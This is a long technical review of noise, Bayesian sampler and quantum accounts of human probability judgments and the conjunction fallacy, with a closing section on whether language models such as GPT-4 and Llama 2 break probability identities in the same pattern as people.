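If answers to the same question vary, answers to two related questions will sometimes come out in the wrong order. Suppose the woman in the weather example recalls eight days to judge "rainy" (latent probability 0.4) and another eight to judge "rainy and cold" (0.3). About 25% of the time, she finds more rainy, cold days in the second set than rainy days in the first. She then commits the conjunction fallacy, even though she doesn't believe that cold, rainy days are more common than rainy ones.

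She could never make this mistake if she used the same eight days for both questions. With 100 fresh days per question, the error rate falls to about 6%.

A prior doesn't change how often the conjunction is rated above one of its parts. It adds β to both counts and divides both by N + 2β, so the larger count still gives the larger answer. Misreading one day in ten raises the rate to about 28%, because it brings the two average answers closer together.

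### The limit of one half

With equal noise and equal sample sizes, the fallacy rate is always below one half. If every rainy day is also cold, "rainy" and "rainy and cold" are equally probable, and her two answers come from identical processes. Each answer then has the same chance of being the higher one, and that chance is less than one half because they sometimes tie. If some rainy days are warm, each recalled day is less likely to count as "rainy and cold", which can only make the fallacy rarer. If she has to choose one of the two and tosses a coin when they tie, the rate can reach one half but not exceed it.

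This limit applies when the conjunction is compared with one particular part. By the same reasoning, noise can place a conjunction above at least one of its two parts at most two thirds of the time, and above both at most one third of the time.

In the Linda problem, 85% of students chose the feminist bank teller over the bank teller. For Bill, whom Tversky and Kahneman described as intelligent but lifeless, more than 85% of people ranked "an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby" above "plays jazz for a hobby". Some of the students in the Linda problem may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reviews experiments that blocked this reading by listing "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option. Other experimenters had people bet real money, or reminded them that both events had to happen.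 These controls lowered the error rate, but with a suitable scenario most people still committed the fallacy, which equal noise in the two judgments cannot explain.

### Two repairs

Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, explained the high rates by extra misreading of conjunctions, at a rate of d + Δd instead of d. The average answer for "A and B" is then higher than the average answer for A when

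Δd × [1 − 2P(A and B)] > (1 − 2d) × [P(A) − P(A and B)]

The left side is the extra pull towards 50% that the conjunction gets, and the right side is the gap this pull has to overcome. Above 0.5 the pull is downward, so the inequality can hold only if the conjunction's probability is below 0.5. It holds most easily when the conjunction is almost as probable as the part. In the weather example with d = 0.1, Δd would have to exceed 0.2, so the woman would have to misread more than 30% of the days she checks for "rainy and cold".

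Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that people draw fewer samples for conjunctions, because checking two things takes longer and the time for sampling may be fixed. A smaller sample needs a larger correction, which also pulls the conjunction further towards 50%. Suppose a part has a latent probability of 0.05 and the conjunction 0.04, and β = 1. With eight samples for the part and four for the conjunction, the average answers are

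part: (8 × 0.05 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.14

conjunction: (4 × 0.04 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.193

The average answer now breaks the conjunction rule, so asking people repeatedly and averaging their answers would not remove the fallacy. Extra misreading gives the same averages if d = 0.1 and Δd = 0.067, but the two changes can produce quite different fallacy rates.

| How the person answers | Average for the part | Average for the conjunction | Conjunction rated higher |
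|---|---|---|---|
| 8 samples for each, β = 1 | 0.14 | 0.132 | 20% |
| 8 samples for the part, 4 for the conjunction, β = 1 | 0.14 | 0.193 | 71% |
| 8 samples for each, extra misreading | 0.14 | 0.193 | 48% |
| 250 samples for each, extra misreading | 0.14 | 0.193 | 94% |

In the second row, most of the fallacies happen when the person finds no examples of either event. Finding none in eight samples gives an answer of 10%, while finding none in four gives 17%. In the third row, the average answers break the rule, but the fallacy rate is below one half because the two answers tie 26% of the time. The fourth row differs from the third only in the number of samples. So neither repair predicts a particular fallacy rate unless something else determines the sample size.

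### The objection from Crupi and Tentori

Crupi and Tentori (2016) made two criticisms of the original noise model in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*. The first is that people's judgments are still systematically biased even if noise causes the conjunction fallacy, which counts against the claim in the 2014 paper's title that people are "surprisingly rational".

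In their paper on high fallacy rates, Costello and Watts accept that people's answers are biased but distinguish the answers from the process that produces them. They call a process rational if its answers approach the correct ones as noise falls to zero. This position is coherent, and the Bayesian sampler meets a similar standard as the number of samples grows. However, the standard concerns only the answers a person would give as noise disappeared, which may never happen.

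Crupi and Tentori's second criticism is that noise doesn't explain the fallacy, and they based it on recent experiments. The relevant question is which added detail produces the fallacy. Tentori, Crupi and Russo studied this in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (2013). They told people that O. has a degree in violin performance and asked which of three statements was most probable:

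- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most people thought that O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, even assuming that O. was a mountaineer, but that O.'s violin degree gave more support to the music lessons. Under either sampling model, the umbrella should cause more fallacies, because "mountaineer and owns an umbrella" is the more probable conjunction and so gets higher answers. But 83% of the fallacies involved the music lessons and 17% the umbrella. In a second scenario, people chose among "M. is Swiss", "M. is Swiss and can ski" and "M. is Swiss and has a driving license". They thought M. was more likely to have a driving license than to be able to ski, but 79% of the fallacies involved skiing.

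Adjusting all estimates towards 50% in the same way cannot reverse the order of any two. If people think a Swiss person is more likely to have a license than to be able to ski, and their beliefs are coherent, they must also think "Swiss and has a license" is more probable than "Swiss and can ski". Zhu and colleagues concede that their sampler can't produce the opposite ranking as it stands. They suggest that a more realistic sampler might, if the first example that comes to mind affects the ones that follow.

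Costello and Watts replied in the same issue of the journal and, according to Zhu and colleagues, pointed out that the noise model can match the reversal with the right parameters. The model's formula for conditional probabilities shows how. Suppose a woman believes that 5% of violin graduates are expert mountaineers. She believes that 60% of all violin graduates give lessons and 90% own umbrellas, but that among the mountaineers 80% give lessons and 60% own umbrellas. With d = 0.1, she reads 14% of graduates as mountaineers, and about two thirds of those aren't. Most of these misread graduates own umbrellas, which raises her estimate for mountaineers. On average she gives a 75% chance that a mountaineer owns an umbrella and a 63% chance that he gives lessons, even though the conjunction with lessons is more probable in her latent beliefs.

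The example works only because she believes that mountaineers are more likely to teach music than to own an umbrella, which few people would believe. The Swiss scenario is easier to explain, since someone could reasonably believe that more Swiss people ski than drive. So the reply shows that the reversal is possible under the noise model, but the umbrella result still counts against the model.

Some earlier evidence points the other way. Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen reported in 1991 that the fallacy was just as common when a conjunction joined facts about two different people, such as Linda being a feminist and Bill playing jazz. Costello and Watts use this result to argue that the probabilities of the parts matter and that a good fit to Linda's description doesn't. But a link between the parts also matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a man was more likely to have had a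 heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. When both facts concerned the same man, 58% committed the fallacy, compared with 29% when the age belonged to a different man. The noise model predicts this direction because heart attacks are more common in men over 55, so the conjunction's probability is closer to that of a heart attack alone when both facts concern the same man. The model still needs one of the repairs to explain the 58%.

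### Fitting the high rates

Costello and Watts tested their repair on data that John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon published in 1996. Participants had judged ten scenarios, including Linda's, with 29 conjunctions in all. The model used d = 0.05 and Δd = 0.015 for every conjunction. For each one, Costello and Watts estimated the latent probabilities of the parts from people's average answers, then tried every coherent latent probability for the conjunction and kept the one that brought the model closest to the observed fallacy rate. The table shows how often people and the fitted model rated the conjunction above one of its parts or above both.

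| Parts | Above one: people | Above one: model | Above both: people | Above both: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 36.5% | 32.3% | 19.3% | 3.1% |
| One likely, one unlikely | 61.2% | 57.2% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Both unlikely | 29.7% | 30.5% | 4.9% | 1.7% |

For the fallacies against one part, the fitted rates correlated with the observed ones at 0.95 and differed from them by 3.9 points on average. The close fit is less impressive because the model had 29 adjustable probabilities for 29 rates. Costello and Watts reply that probability theory confines each probability to a range about 0.15 wide, so the model could fit only a tiny fraction of all possible results. But the simulated person checks 250 memories per question, and at d = 0.05 her answers have a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points. Moving a conjunction's probability by 15 points is therefore enough to take the fallacy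 rate from almost zero to its maximum, so the narrow range barely limits the rates the model can fit, except the highest ones.

The inequality implies that conjunction fallacy rates can exceed 50% only when the conjunction's probability is below 0.5 and close to that of its less likely part. Of the ten conjunctions with one likely and one unlikely part, nine had rates of 50% or more, and the tenth had 48%. Of the other 19, only two exceeded 50%, at 51% and 54%. These results fit the prediction well, but the highest observed rate was 84%, and the model reached only 66% for that conjunction.

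The model also underpredicts how much higher people rated the conjunctions. For the ten conjunctions with one likely and one unlikely part, people's average rating was 4 to 21 points higher for the conjunction than for the unlikely part, and about 10 points higher overall. In the simulation, the difference was never more than 1 point. In the most extreme case, people's average was 21% for the unlikely part and 42% for the conjunction, while the model predicted 22% for the conjunction. Reaching 42% would require at least 38% of the memories checked for that conjunction to be misread, instead of 6.5%.

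A smaller sample might bring the model closer to both results. If people rate the conjunction about 10 points above its part on average, but rate it higher only about 64% of the time, the difference between the two ratings must have a standard deviation of roughly 30 points, compared with about 2 in the simulation. The model would come closer to people's answers with much more misreading of conjunctions and about ten memories instead of 250. Ten is also closer to the sample sizes estimated from other experiments.

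Neither change would necessarily explain why people rate a conjunction above both of its parts, which they did 9.1% of the time overall, compared with 1.5% in the simulation. Crupi, Elia and colleagues (2018), in *Double Conjunction Fallacies in Physicians’ Probability Judgment*, found a significant number of these errors when doctors judged diagnoses and prognoses. They also cite Tversky and Kahneman's scenario about Peter, a college runner who had run a mile in 4:06. 48% of people thought he was more likely to run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish in under four minutes than to do either one alone. This is above the equal-noise limit of one third, so explaining it would also require extra noise or smaller samples for conjunctions.

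### Evidence from outside the fallacy

The repairs would be more convincing if other data showed the same extra noise or smaller samples. Costello and Watts looked for this in experiments by Jiaying Zhao, Anuj Shah and Daniel Osherson. People saw sets of 20 colored shapes and estimated the probability that a random shape was red, for example, or that it was a red square. Their estimates typically differed from the known true probabilities by 8 points for conjunctions and 3 points for single features. The best fit was d = 0.05 and Δd = 0.04.

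However, the model gets the size of one of the errors wrong. When the true probability of a conjunction was 0.4, people's average estimates in the two experiments were 0.50 and 0.51. A pull towards 0.5 could hardly move an estimate that far, and the fitted model gave 0.42. When the true probability was 0.8, people's estimates stayed at about 0.8, although the model predicted 0.75. People seem to have overestimated the conjunctions rather than pulled their estimates towards 0.5.

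The spread of estimates better supports the idea that conjunctions are noisier. In the same experiments, estimates of conjunctions with a true probability of 0.4 had standard deviations of 10 and 16 points, compared with 7 and 8 points for single features with a probability of 0.6. If people sample their memories, the two should have almost the same spread unless the sample sizes differ, because p(1 − p) is 0.24 for both. Extra misreading changes the spread very little here, so the result favors smaller samples for conjunctions. If people instead went through the same memories each time, as in the simulation, it would favor extra misreading. Differences between people also add to the spread, so we can't use these figures to work out exactly how many samples anyone drew.

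In Costello's earlier weather experiment, the extra noise in estimates of conjunctions depended on the wording. Among people who estimated how many of 100 days would have the weather described, the standard deviation averaged 16 points for single events and 22 for conjunctions. Among people who gave probabilities, the averages were about 22 and 23. The Linda problem uses the probability wording, for which the evidence of extra noise is weaker.

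The best independent support comes from the addition rule. Extra misreading should make Z1 rise from negative to positive as the two events become more probable, a prediction Costello and Watts made without using fallacy rates. Across 24 averages from that experiment (12 pairs of events under two wordings), Z1 correlated at 0.58 with the sum of the two answers and had the predicted sign in 19 cases. The slopes in the two groups imply a Δd between about 0.02 and 0.06, close to the values of 0.015 and 0.04 that Costello and Watts fitted elsewhere. But a Δd of this size can raise a conjunction at most 6 points above its part, which is too little to explain the average excess of 10 points in Fisk and Pidgeon's data or the larger excesses in particular scenarios.

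Both repairs also need a further assumption to explain why fallacies are more common when people choose between statements than when they estimate probabilities. A person who is choosing could easily use the same samples for both statements, and would then never commit the fallacy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples, and that having to give a number leads them to draw more samples. Costello and Watts suggest that giving a number makes people pay more attention and misread less. Either could be true, but both explanations came after the finding.

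Some independent evidence supports the direction of the repairs, but not the size that the Linda problem requires. Asking each person the same questions several times could help to settle this. The spread of a person's answers to simple questions and to "and" questions would give separate estimates of the two sample sizes, and the models could then predict that person's fallacy rate without being fitted to any fallacies.

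## Do the data need a coherent belief underneath, or would other accounts fit as well?

The main evidence that people have coherent probabilities behind their answers is the pattern in the eight identities, but someone who knew nothing about the weather could produce it too by answering 25% to every question. Z1 and Z2 each add two answers and subtract two, so they would equal zero. Z3 to Z6 each add one more answer than they subtract, so they would equal 0.25. Z7 and Z8 each add two more than they subtract, so they would equal 0.50. These are almost exactly the Dublin students' averages.

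The identities can't rule him out because they measure only half of the readout. Suppose that every average answer follows the rule

average answer = a × p + b

with the same a and b for every event. If the latent probabilities are coherent, they cancel in every identity, as they did in the noise model (where a = 1 − 2d and b = d). Z1 is then 0, Z3 is b and Z7 is 2b, whatever a is. The man who always says 25% has a = 0, so his answers don't depend on any latent probabilities, coherent or otherwise.

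Zhu and Griffiths raise the same problem using the example of someone who always answers 0.5, which gives 0.5 for Z3 to Z6 and 1 for Z7 and Z8. The Bayesian sampler predicts these values for a person who draws no samples and reports the middle of her prior. They reply that people rarely give the same answer to every question. That is true, but the case for coherence then needs evidence from outside the identities that answers rise and fall with the probabilities of the events.

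Probabilities with a known total can help measure a. The probabilities of the four combinations of two events (both, only the first, only the second, neither) must add up to 1, so the average answers should add up to a + 4b. Costello and colleagues asked 19 Dublin students about all four combinations for five pairs of future events, such as a rise in Irish cigarette taxes and a later fall in smoking. The four answers added up to about 1.75, and Z3 to Z6 give a b of about 0.36, which leaves a at about 0.32. If the students' latent probabilities were coherent, a 10-point difference between two of them produced a difference of only about 3 points between the average answers.

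Averaging over people can also hide incoherence. If half the students overshot the addition rule by 0.28 every time and the other half undershot it by 0.28, Z1 would have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.28, close to the published figures of −0.04 and 0.28. Random scatter would produce the same figures. Researchers can distinguish lasting biases from random scatter only by repeating the questions, because a person with a lasting bias would have the same Z1 in every round.

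### Averaging the parts

Costello and Watts argued that if people used separate heuristics, there would be no reason for the errors to cancel. In 2016 the psychologists Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and Anders Winman replied that all the predictions tested in the 2014 paper also follow from a heuristic they had proposed earlier for combining probabilities. With this kind of heuristic, people judge "A and B" by averaging the probabilities of A and B instead of considering how often both happen.

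Suppose a woman gives 70% of the weight to the less probable part for "and" questions, and 70% to the more probable part for "or" questions. She thinks that 40% of days are rainy and 50% are cold. Her answers are

rainy and cold: 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.43

rainy or cold: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.47

Z1 is 0.40 + 0.50 − 0.43 − 0.47 = 0. It is zero for any pair of events, because the two questions swap the weights and so the two answers always add up to P(A) + P(B). She also gives 0.43 for "rainy and not cold" and 0.53 for "cold and not rainy", so Z5 and Z6 are both 0.46. They are equal for every pair. If w is the weight on the less probable part in "and" questions, and m is the distance from 0.5 of whichever event is farther from it, then

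Z5 = Z6 = 0.5 − (2w − 1) × m

It follows algebraically that Z2 is zero, Z3 and Z4 equal Z5, and Z7 and Z8 are twice Z5. This woman reproduces the whole pattern without noise, and her beliefs are badly incoherent. She thinks that "rainy and cold" and "rainy and not cold" together cover 86% of days, but that only 40% of days are rainy.

The heuristic does not easily explain the size of the identities. In the 2014 experiments, the average answers for the more common kinds of weather (cold, windy and cloudy) were 0.72 to 0.75, so m is often about 0.25. For Z5 to be as low as the observed 0.25, people would have to put almost all the weight on the less probable part.

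A weighted average of two probabilities must also lie between them, but people's answers don't always. In the first 2014 experiment, "cold and windy" averaged 0.64, below both "cold" (0.74) and "windy" (0.72). "Cloudy and cold" also fell clearly below both of its parts. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, also object that averaging can't easily explain why the conjunction fallacy depends on how the two events are linked. For example, a man's age matters more when judging whether he will have a heart attack than whether someone else will, but the average of the two probabilities is the same in both cases.

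Costello and Watts published a reply in the same journal. In a 2018 paper, Costello and colleagues argued that anyone who proposes a heuristic must first show that noise in a correct process can't explain the errors. By the same standard, the identities would support coherent beliefs only if no heuristic could explain them, and an averaging rule comes close to doing so. Better evidence against averaging comes from conjunctions judged less likely than either of their parts and from the links between events.

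### When one judgment changes the next

The quantum account does not assume that people hold one fixed set of probabilities. Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues proposed in 2011 that people's judgments follow the rules for calculating probabilities in quantum theory. They borrowed the mathematics without making any claim about physics in the brain. Their central idea is that answering one question changes the state of mind in which a person answers the next.

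The state of mind can be drawn as an arrow, and each possible answer as a line. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's line. Once a person chooses an answer, the arrow moves onto its line, and the next judgment starts from there.

Suppose that after a person reads about Linda, their arrow is 30 degrees from the "feminist" line, and the "bank teller" line is 45 degrees beyond that, 75 degrees from the arrow. (The angles are invented.) If the person judges "bank teller" directly, the probability is cos² 75°, or 7%. If they consider feminism first, the probability of "feminist" is cos² 30°, or 75%, and the probability of "bank teller" from there is cos² 45°, or 50%. Multiplying these gives 37.5% for "feminist and bank teller", far more than for "bank teller" alone. Thinking of Linda as a feminist makes it easier to imagine her as a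 feminist who works in a bank.

The same calculation gives 12.5% for "not a feminist, and a bank teller". The two kinds of bank teller add up to 50%, but her direct answer was 7%. The difference, −43 points, is the interference term, δ. No coherent set of probabilities could underlie these answers. Feminism, which she judged first, shows no interference, because "feminist and bank teller" and "feminist and not a bank teller" add up to exactly 75%.

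Interference disappears when the lines coincide or are at right angles. The events are then "compatible", and the quantum rules reduce to ordinary probability theory. Busemeyer and colleagues expect compatibility when people know the events together and judge them from the same background knowledge. For incompatible events, they assume that people consider a cause before its effect or, if neither event causes the other, the more probable event first.

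This theory explains why an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. It predicts a specific relationship between the answers people give when two questions are asked in one order and in the other, and Zheng Wang and Busemeyer found that this relationship holds very reliably. The noise model treats every estimate as independent of the others, so it predicts no such effects unless, as Costello and colleagues suggest, recently used memories are more likely to enter the next sample.

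### Noise against quantum

Costello and colleagues compared the two models in four experiments. The quantum model rules out most of the deviations that the noise model predicts. In the quantum model, if A causes B, only identities containing P(B) on its own can differ from zero, and Z4 and Z6 must then have opposite signs. The noise model predicts that all the identities below are positive. The last column averages the 19 students' answers over the five pairs of future events. Δd is the extra misreading rate for "and" and "or" questions.

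| Identity | Noise model (approximate) | Quantum model, A causes B | Students' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | d + Δd | 0 | 0.41 |
| Z4 | d + Δd | δ | 0.36 |
| Z5 | d + Δd | 0 | 0.31 |
| Z6 | d + Δd | −δ | 0.36 |
| Z7 | 2(d + Δd) | 0 | 0.72 |
| Four combinations minus 1 | 2(d + Δd) | 0 | 0.75 |

Every average was positive for every pair of events. Costello and colleagues reanalyzed the 2014 weather answers as another of the four experiments and found the same result for all nine pairs. The quantum model can't explain this even if people differ, because the averages of δ and −δ must still have opposite signs.

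The remaining evidence comes from conjunction fallacies in the other reanalyzed experiment. Between 37% and 66% of people committed the fallacy, depending on the pair of weather events, although weather events ought to be compatible. Costello and colleagues checked whether they were by comparing people who thought A more probable with people who thought B more probable. If the order of consideration mattered, the two groups should have judged "A and B" differently, but the difference was clear for only one of the 12 pairs. This check is indirect, and a comparison between groups of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

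The final experiment gave 85 Americans six short scenarios and had them rank statements by probability. In one, the statements included that an electrician named Jerry had won 10 million dollars in the lottery (the cause), that he would retire within five years (the effect), and that both were true (the conjunction). People ranked the conjunction above the cause 18% of the time and above the effect 13% of the time. The quantum model predicts only the second error, apart from occasional slips. Random ranking would put the conjunction above the cause half the time, so careless answers could produce the whole 18% only if more than a third of the rankings were random. That seems too many for people who had all passed an attention check.

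The noise model also made a more distinctive prediction, that people should commit the fallacy about equally often when comparing "A and B" with A and when comparing "not A and not B" with "not B". This is because the probabilities in each pair differ by the same amount, P(A and not B). Across 20 matched comparisons, the two fallacy rates correlated at 0.76. Both coherent beliefs and the averaging rule imply this match.

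The identities are the strongest part of the case, but they rule out a quantum model only if it has no readout error. Coherent beliefs without readout error would fail too, since they also predict zero for every identity. If people's beliefs followed quantum rules and the readout turned each p into a × p + b, all the identities could be positive. Interference would still show up as a gap between Z4 and Z6. For the five pairs of future events, that gap ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, which gives no sign of a large interference term, although a sample of 19 students is too small to rule out a modest one.

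Costello and colleagues also simulated 10,000 people for each of the 21 weather pairs. Each simulated person had coherent latent probabilities, drew 25 samples per answer and misread up to a quarter of them (slightly more for "and" and "or" questions). On average, the simulated fallacy rates were within about 7 points of the real ones. However, the program derived the latent probabilities from the students' answers, and where those answers broke the rules of probability, it moved the conjunction to the nearest coherent value. So the simulation shows that coherent beliefs can come close to the data, but it doesn't show whether incoherent beliefs would come closer.

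The simulated average for Z3 to Z6 was 0.19, compared with about 0.25 for the students. Costello and colleagues prefer to judge the noise rate by the most common value, about 0.1 in both cases, because a long tail of high values pulls up the average. But the model's formula describes averages, and the average value of an identity still reflects the average misreading rate if people differ in how often they misread, so the model has to account for the tail too.

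### Judgments about an election

A newer quantum model, the quantum sequential sampler, has its own readout process. In this model, a person's beliefs can lie anywhere between fully coherent and strongly quantum. She turns a belief into an answer by gathering evidence bit by bit, and when she stops depends on what she has found. The Bayesian sampler instead fixes the number of samples in advance.

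Huang and colleagues tested the model on 1,162 Americans recruited online shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person estimated 78 probabilities of Donald Trump or Joe Biden winning particular states, alone and in combination. Z1 and Z2 were again consistent with zero, and Z3 to Z8 were not. People rated 36.7% of the conjunctions above both of their parts, slightly more than the one third that equal noise allows. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions with tempting wrong answers, committed fewer fallacies.

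The most surprising result was that probabilities for complementary events, such as Biden and Trump winning the same state, added up to more than 1 in 72.1% of cases. Earlier studies usually found that such pairs add up to 1 on average, as both sampling models predict. The slider's starting point of 50 would not explain the high sums, because answers near the middle would have added up to about 1. Huang and colleagues suggest that naming two rival candidates, instead of asking about an event and its negation, may have encouraged the overestimates.

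This result is a problem for the Bayesian sampler with a symmetric prior, but it doesn't support quantum beliefs. Quantum theory also requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1, so in the new model, too, the excess has to come from the readout. A sampling model could produce it with a prior that has more imaginary hits than misses, or by assuming that people mistake misses for hits more often than the reverse. The drawback is that the correction would then depend on the topic, because people judging dice rolls leaned towards low answers.

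*Quantum Sequential Sampler*, the conference paper that introduced the model, claimed the best performance to date on the largest collection of probability judgments. In a later talk, Huang and colleagues reported that the model also outperformed both sampling models on what they call "normality identities" and best captured the relationship between reflection scores and errors, though they acknowledged limitations.

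For the comparison in the journal paper, Huang and colleagues also changed the Bayesian sampler. When the sample is small, the original model rules out most of the numbers people actually choose, so they assumed that a person reports a random draw from her updated distribution instead of its mean. With eight samples, β = 1 and a latent probability of 0.5, this raises the standard deviation of her answers from 14 points to about 20. This version might therefore fit poorly even if the original would not.

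Any advantage of the new model could come from its more flexible readout rather than its quantum part. The quantum part explains the advantage only if the same readout fits worse with coherent probabilities. Costello, Zhu and Huang, each working with colleagues, also reported results that favored their own models.

### One correction for every event?

The single-correction test is whether one rule, a × p + b, can make everyone's averaged answers coherent. Passing requires Z1 to be zero and Z5 to equal Z6 for each pair of events, not just on average across pairs. The table uses the averages that Costello and colleagues published for the 66 Dublin students, with Z1 calculated as Z4 − Z5.

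| Events (A, B) | Z1 | Z5 | Z6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, rainy | −0.08 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Rainy, windy | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Sunny, rainy | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Cold, cloudy | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Windy, cold | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Cold, sunny | −0.07 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Cloudy, icy | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Icy, windy | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Sunny, icy | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

(The published Z3 for "windy" and "cold", 0.56, is about twice what the other identities imply. Changing it to 0.28 also repairs the overall Z3 average that didn't fit the algebra earlier.)

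Most rows come fairly close to passing. The standard error for each number is about 0.03, so the Z1 values of −0.10 and −0.11 are probably small but real departures from zero. Allowing for extra misreading of "and" and "or" questions helps with some rows but not with "cloudy" and "rainy".

That first row is a clear failure. Z5 exceeds Z6 by 0.23, about six standard errors, but extra misreading at the rates Costello and Watts fitted elsewhere, up to 0.04, could create a difference of at most 0.08. The averaging rule also fails here, because it requires Z5 and Z6 to be equal. The failure doesn't show in the overall averages because smaller differences in the other direction cancel it, leaving Z5 and Z6 at 0.26 each.

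The weather experiment is a demanding test of whether people's answers fit coherent beliefs plus a correction. It has 42 separate averages (six single events and four combinations for each of nine pairs). Coherent beliefs about these events have 15 free numbers and the correction adds two, which leaves 25 constraints. Within one topic, people's answers come close to meeting them, with a few exceptions. But different topics need different corrections. The value of b was about 0.25 for the weather and 0.36 for the future events, and the election answers were too high on both sides of the same question. People might plausibly be noisier about unfamiliar subjects, but a correction that has to be estimated again for each subject can't be used to predict answers about a new one.

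## Do language models make the same errors as people, and for the same reason?

Language models break the probability identities in the same pattern as people. Zhu and Griffiths showed this in January 2024 with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and the 70-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

The researchers wrote 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, and half concerned things that might be true by 2025, such as "Greece left the EU" or "AI has made full-length movies". For each pair, the models gave six probabilities: for A, for B, for both, for either, and for each event without the other. The researchers put each question in a separate prompt, so a model couldn't adjust a new answer to fit its earlier ones, and asked for only a number between 0 and 1. They ran the models at temperatures of 0 and 1, and repeated each question five times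 at temperature 1.

In all four models, the more an identity's added terms outnumbered its subtracted ones, the further it deviated from zero. Repeated answers varied most when their average was near 50%. Within each company's pair, the larger model had smaller deviations, less variable answers and less pull towards the middle, but it still wasn't coherent. These models are now old, but *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found incoherence too large for rounding to explain in all 15 models it tested.

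The resemblance doesn't show that people and language models make errors for the same reason, since even someone who answers 25% to every question produces this pattern. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't clearly separate the noise model from the Bayesian sampler. They asked no conditional questions, for which the two predict different averages. They favor the Bayesian sampler mainly because of an argument about how language models work.

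### What does a language model sample?

In the sampling models, a person has no answer until she has drawn samples. A language model that replies with only a number works in the opposite order. It first computes a probability for every number it could write, and then draws one. *ConfTuner* (2025), a paper on training models to state their confidence, describes how to see this whole distribution. The researchers give the model a text that ends in "Confidence:" and compute its probability of continuing with each whole number from 0 to 100.

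Suppose a model is about to state the chance of rain, and it gives a probability of 0.2 to writing "30%", 0.5 to "40%", 0.2 to "50%" and 0.1 to "70%". *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a formula for how the temperature T changes these probabilities. The program divides each candidate's score by T before converting the scores into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and the answers average 43%. Near T = 0 the model almost always writes 40%. At T = 2 the probabilities are more even, and the average rises to 45%.

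Randomly sampling an answer at temperature 1 adds scatter but no bias, because repeated answers average out to the mean of the distribution. In Costello and Watts's model, by contrast, the misreadings happen before the count and shift its average. Over 24 pairs of events, random sampling at temperature 1 would push the value of an identity up about as often as down. At temperature 0, almost no randomness remains. Zhu and Griffiths's text gives no separate figures for the two settings, but random sampling can't explain a consistent deviation at either.

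A deviation at temperature 0 would be especially hard for the models of human judgment to explain, because the answers hardly vary. To match such stable answers, the Bayesian sampler would need so many samples that its prior would hardly matter, as with people who give nearly the same answer every time. The noise model could still fit, but the noise would add nothing to the explanation, because one could simply say that the language model applies a fixed formula to p.

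Noise in human judgment could still affect models indirectly, because they learn from text written by people, whose stated probabilities already lean towards the middle. A model that had learned to give the average human answer would inherit the bias without any noise of its own. If so, the deviations should approach the human level as models grow and then stay there. Zhu and Griffiths found that the deviations shrink with size, but they tested only two sizes from each company, which is too few to tell where the shrinking would stop.

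### From the next word to a latent probability

Zhu and Griffiths argue in four steps that predicting the next word can amount to Bayesian inference about an event's probability. Let w be the number the model writes and t a possible value of the latent probability.

First, they assume that the text is exchangeable, meaning that its probability doesn't depend on the order of its parts. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti then allows them to write the model's prediction as an average over hidden causes:

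P(w | question) = ∫ P(w | t) × P(t | question) dt

Second, they assume that the model reports truthfully, so P(w | t) is 1 when w equals t and 0 otherwise. The model's distribution over numbers is then its belief about t. Third, at temperature 0 the model writes the most probable number, which is the mode of that belief. Fourth, they replace the mode with the mean:

answer ≈ ∫ t × P(question | t) × P(t) dt / ∫ P(question | t) × P(t) dt

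This has the same form as the answer in the Bayesian sampler, with the words of the question in place of the remembered days.

Exchangeability is a natural assumption for coin tosses, where the hidden cause is the coin's chance of heads. It is false for words, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things. Zhu and Griffiths concede that it may not hold for individual words but consider it a useful approximation at the level of meaning.

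Even if exchangeability held, the hidden cause in de Finetti's theorem is whatever makes the parts of the text independent of one another, which need not be the probability of rain. The question contains no rainy or dry days to count, so P(question | t) would have to mean something like the chance that someone would ask this question if the probability of rain were t. The sample size N has no obvious counterpart, so we can't use the argument to predict how large the deviations should be.

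Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models update like Bayesian learners when they see a list of examples. A Bayesian learner that extends an exchangeable list (one whose order doesn't matter) with its own predictions should, on average, leave its forecast for later items unchanged. They found violations of this condition, and the models' uncertainty didn't fall with more data as a Bayesian learner's should. They concluded that the models weren't doing Bayesian inference. This undermines the general premise that language models are Bayesian, but it bears only indirectly on Zhu and Griffiths's experiment, where each prompt contained a single question and no list.

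Truthful report is also a strong assumption, because a next-word predictor learns which numbers people write, and those numbers depend on more than the event's probability. If people's answers are already pulled towards 50%, that pull belongs in P(w | t), the step the assumption removes.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a way to check whether a stated probability could be the belief a model acts on. Suppose a model states the probability that a patient has a disease and then decides whether to order a test. If that probability captures everything the model has concluded about the patient, then among patients with the same stated probability, those the model chose to test should be ill as often as the rest. If they are ill more often, the model acted on information missing from its stated probability.

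### Does the argument predict a pull towards 50%?

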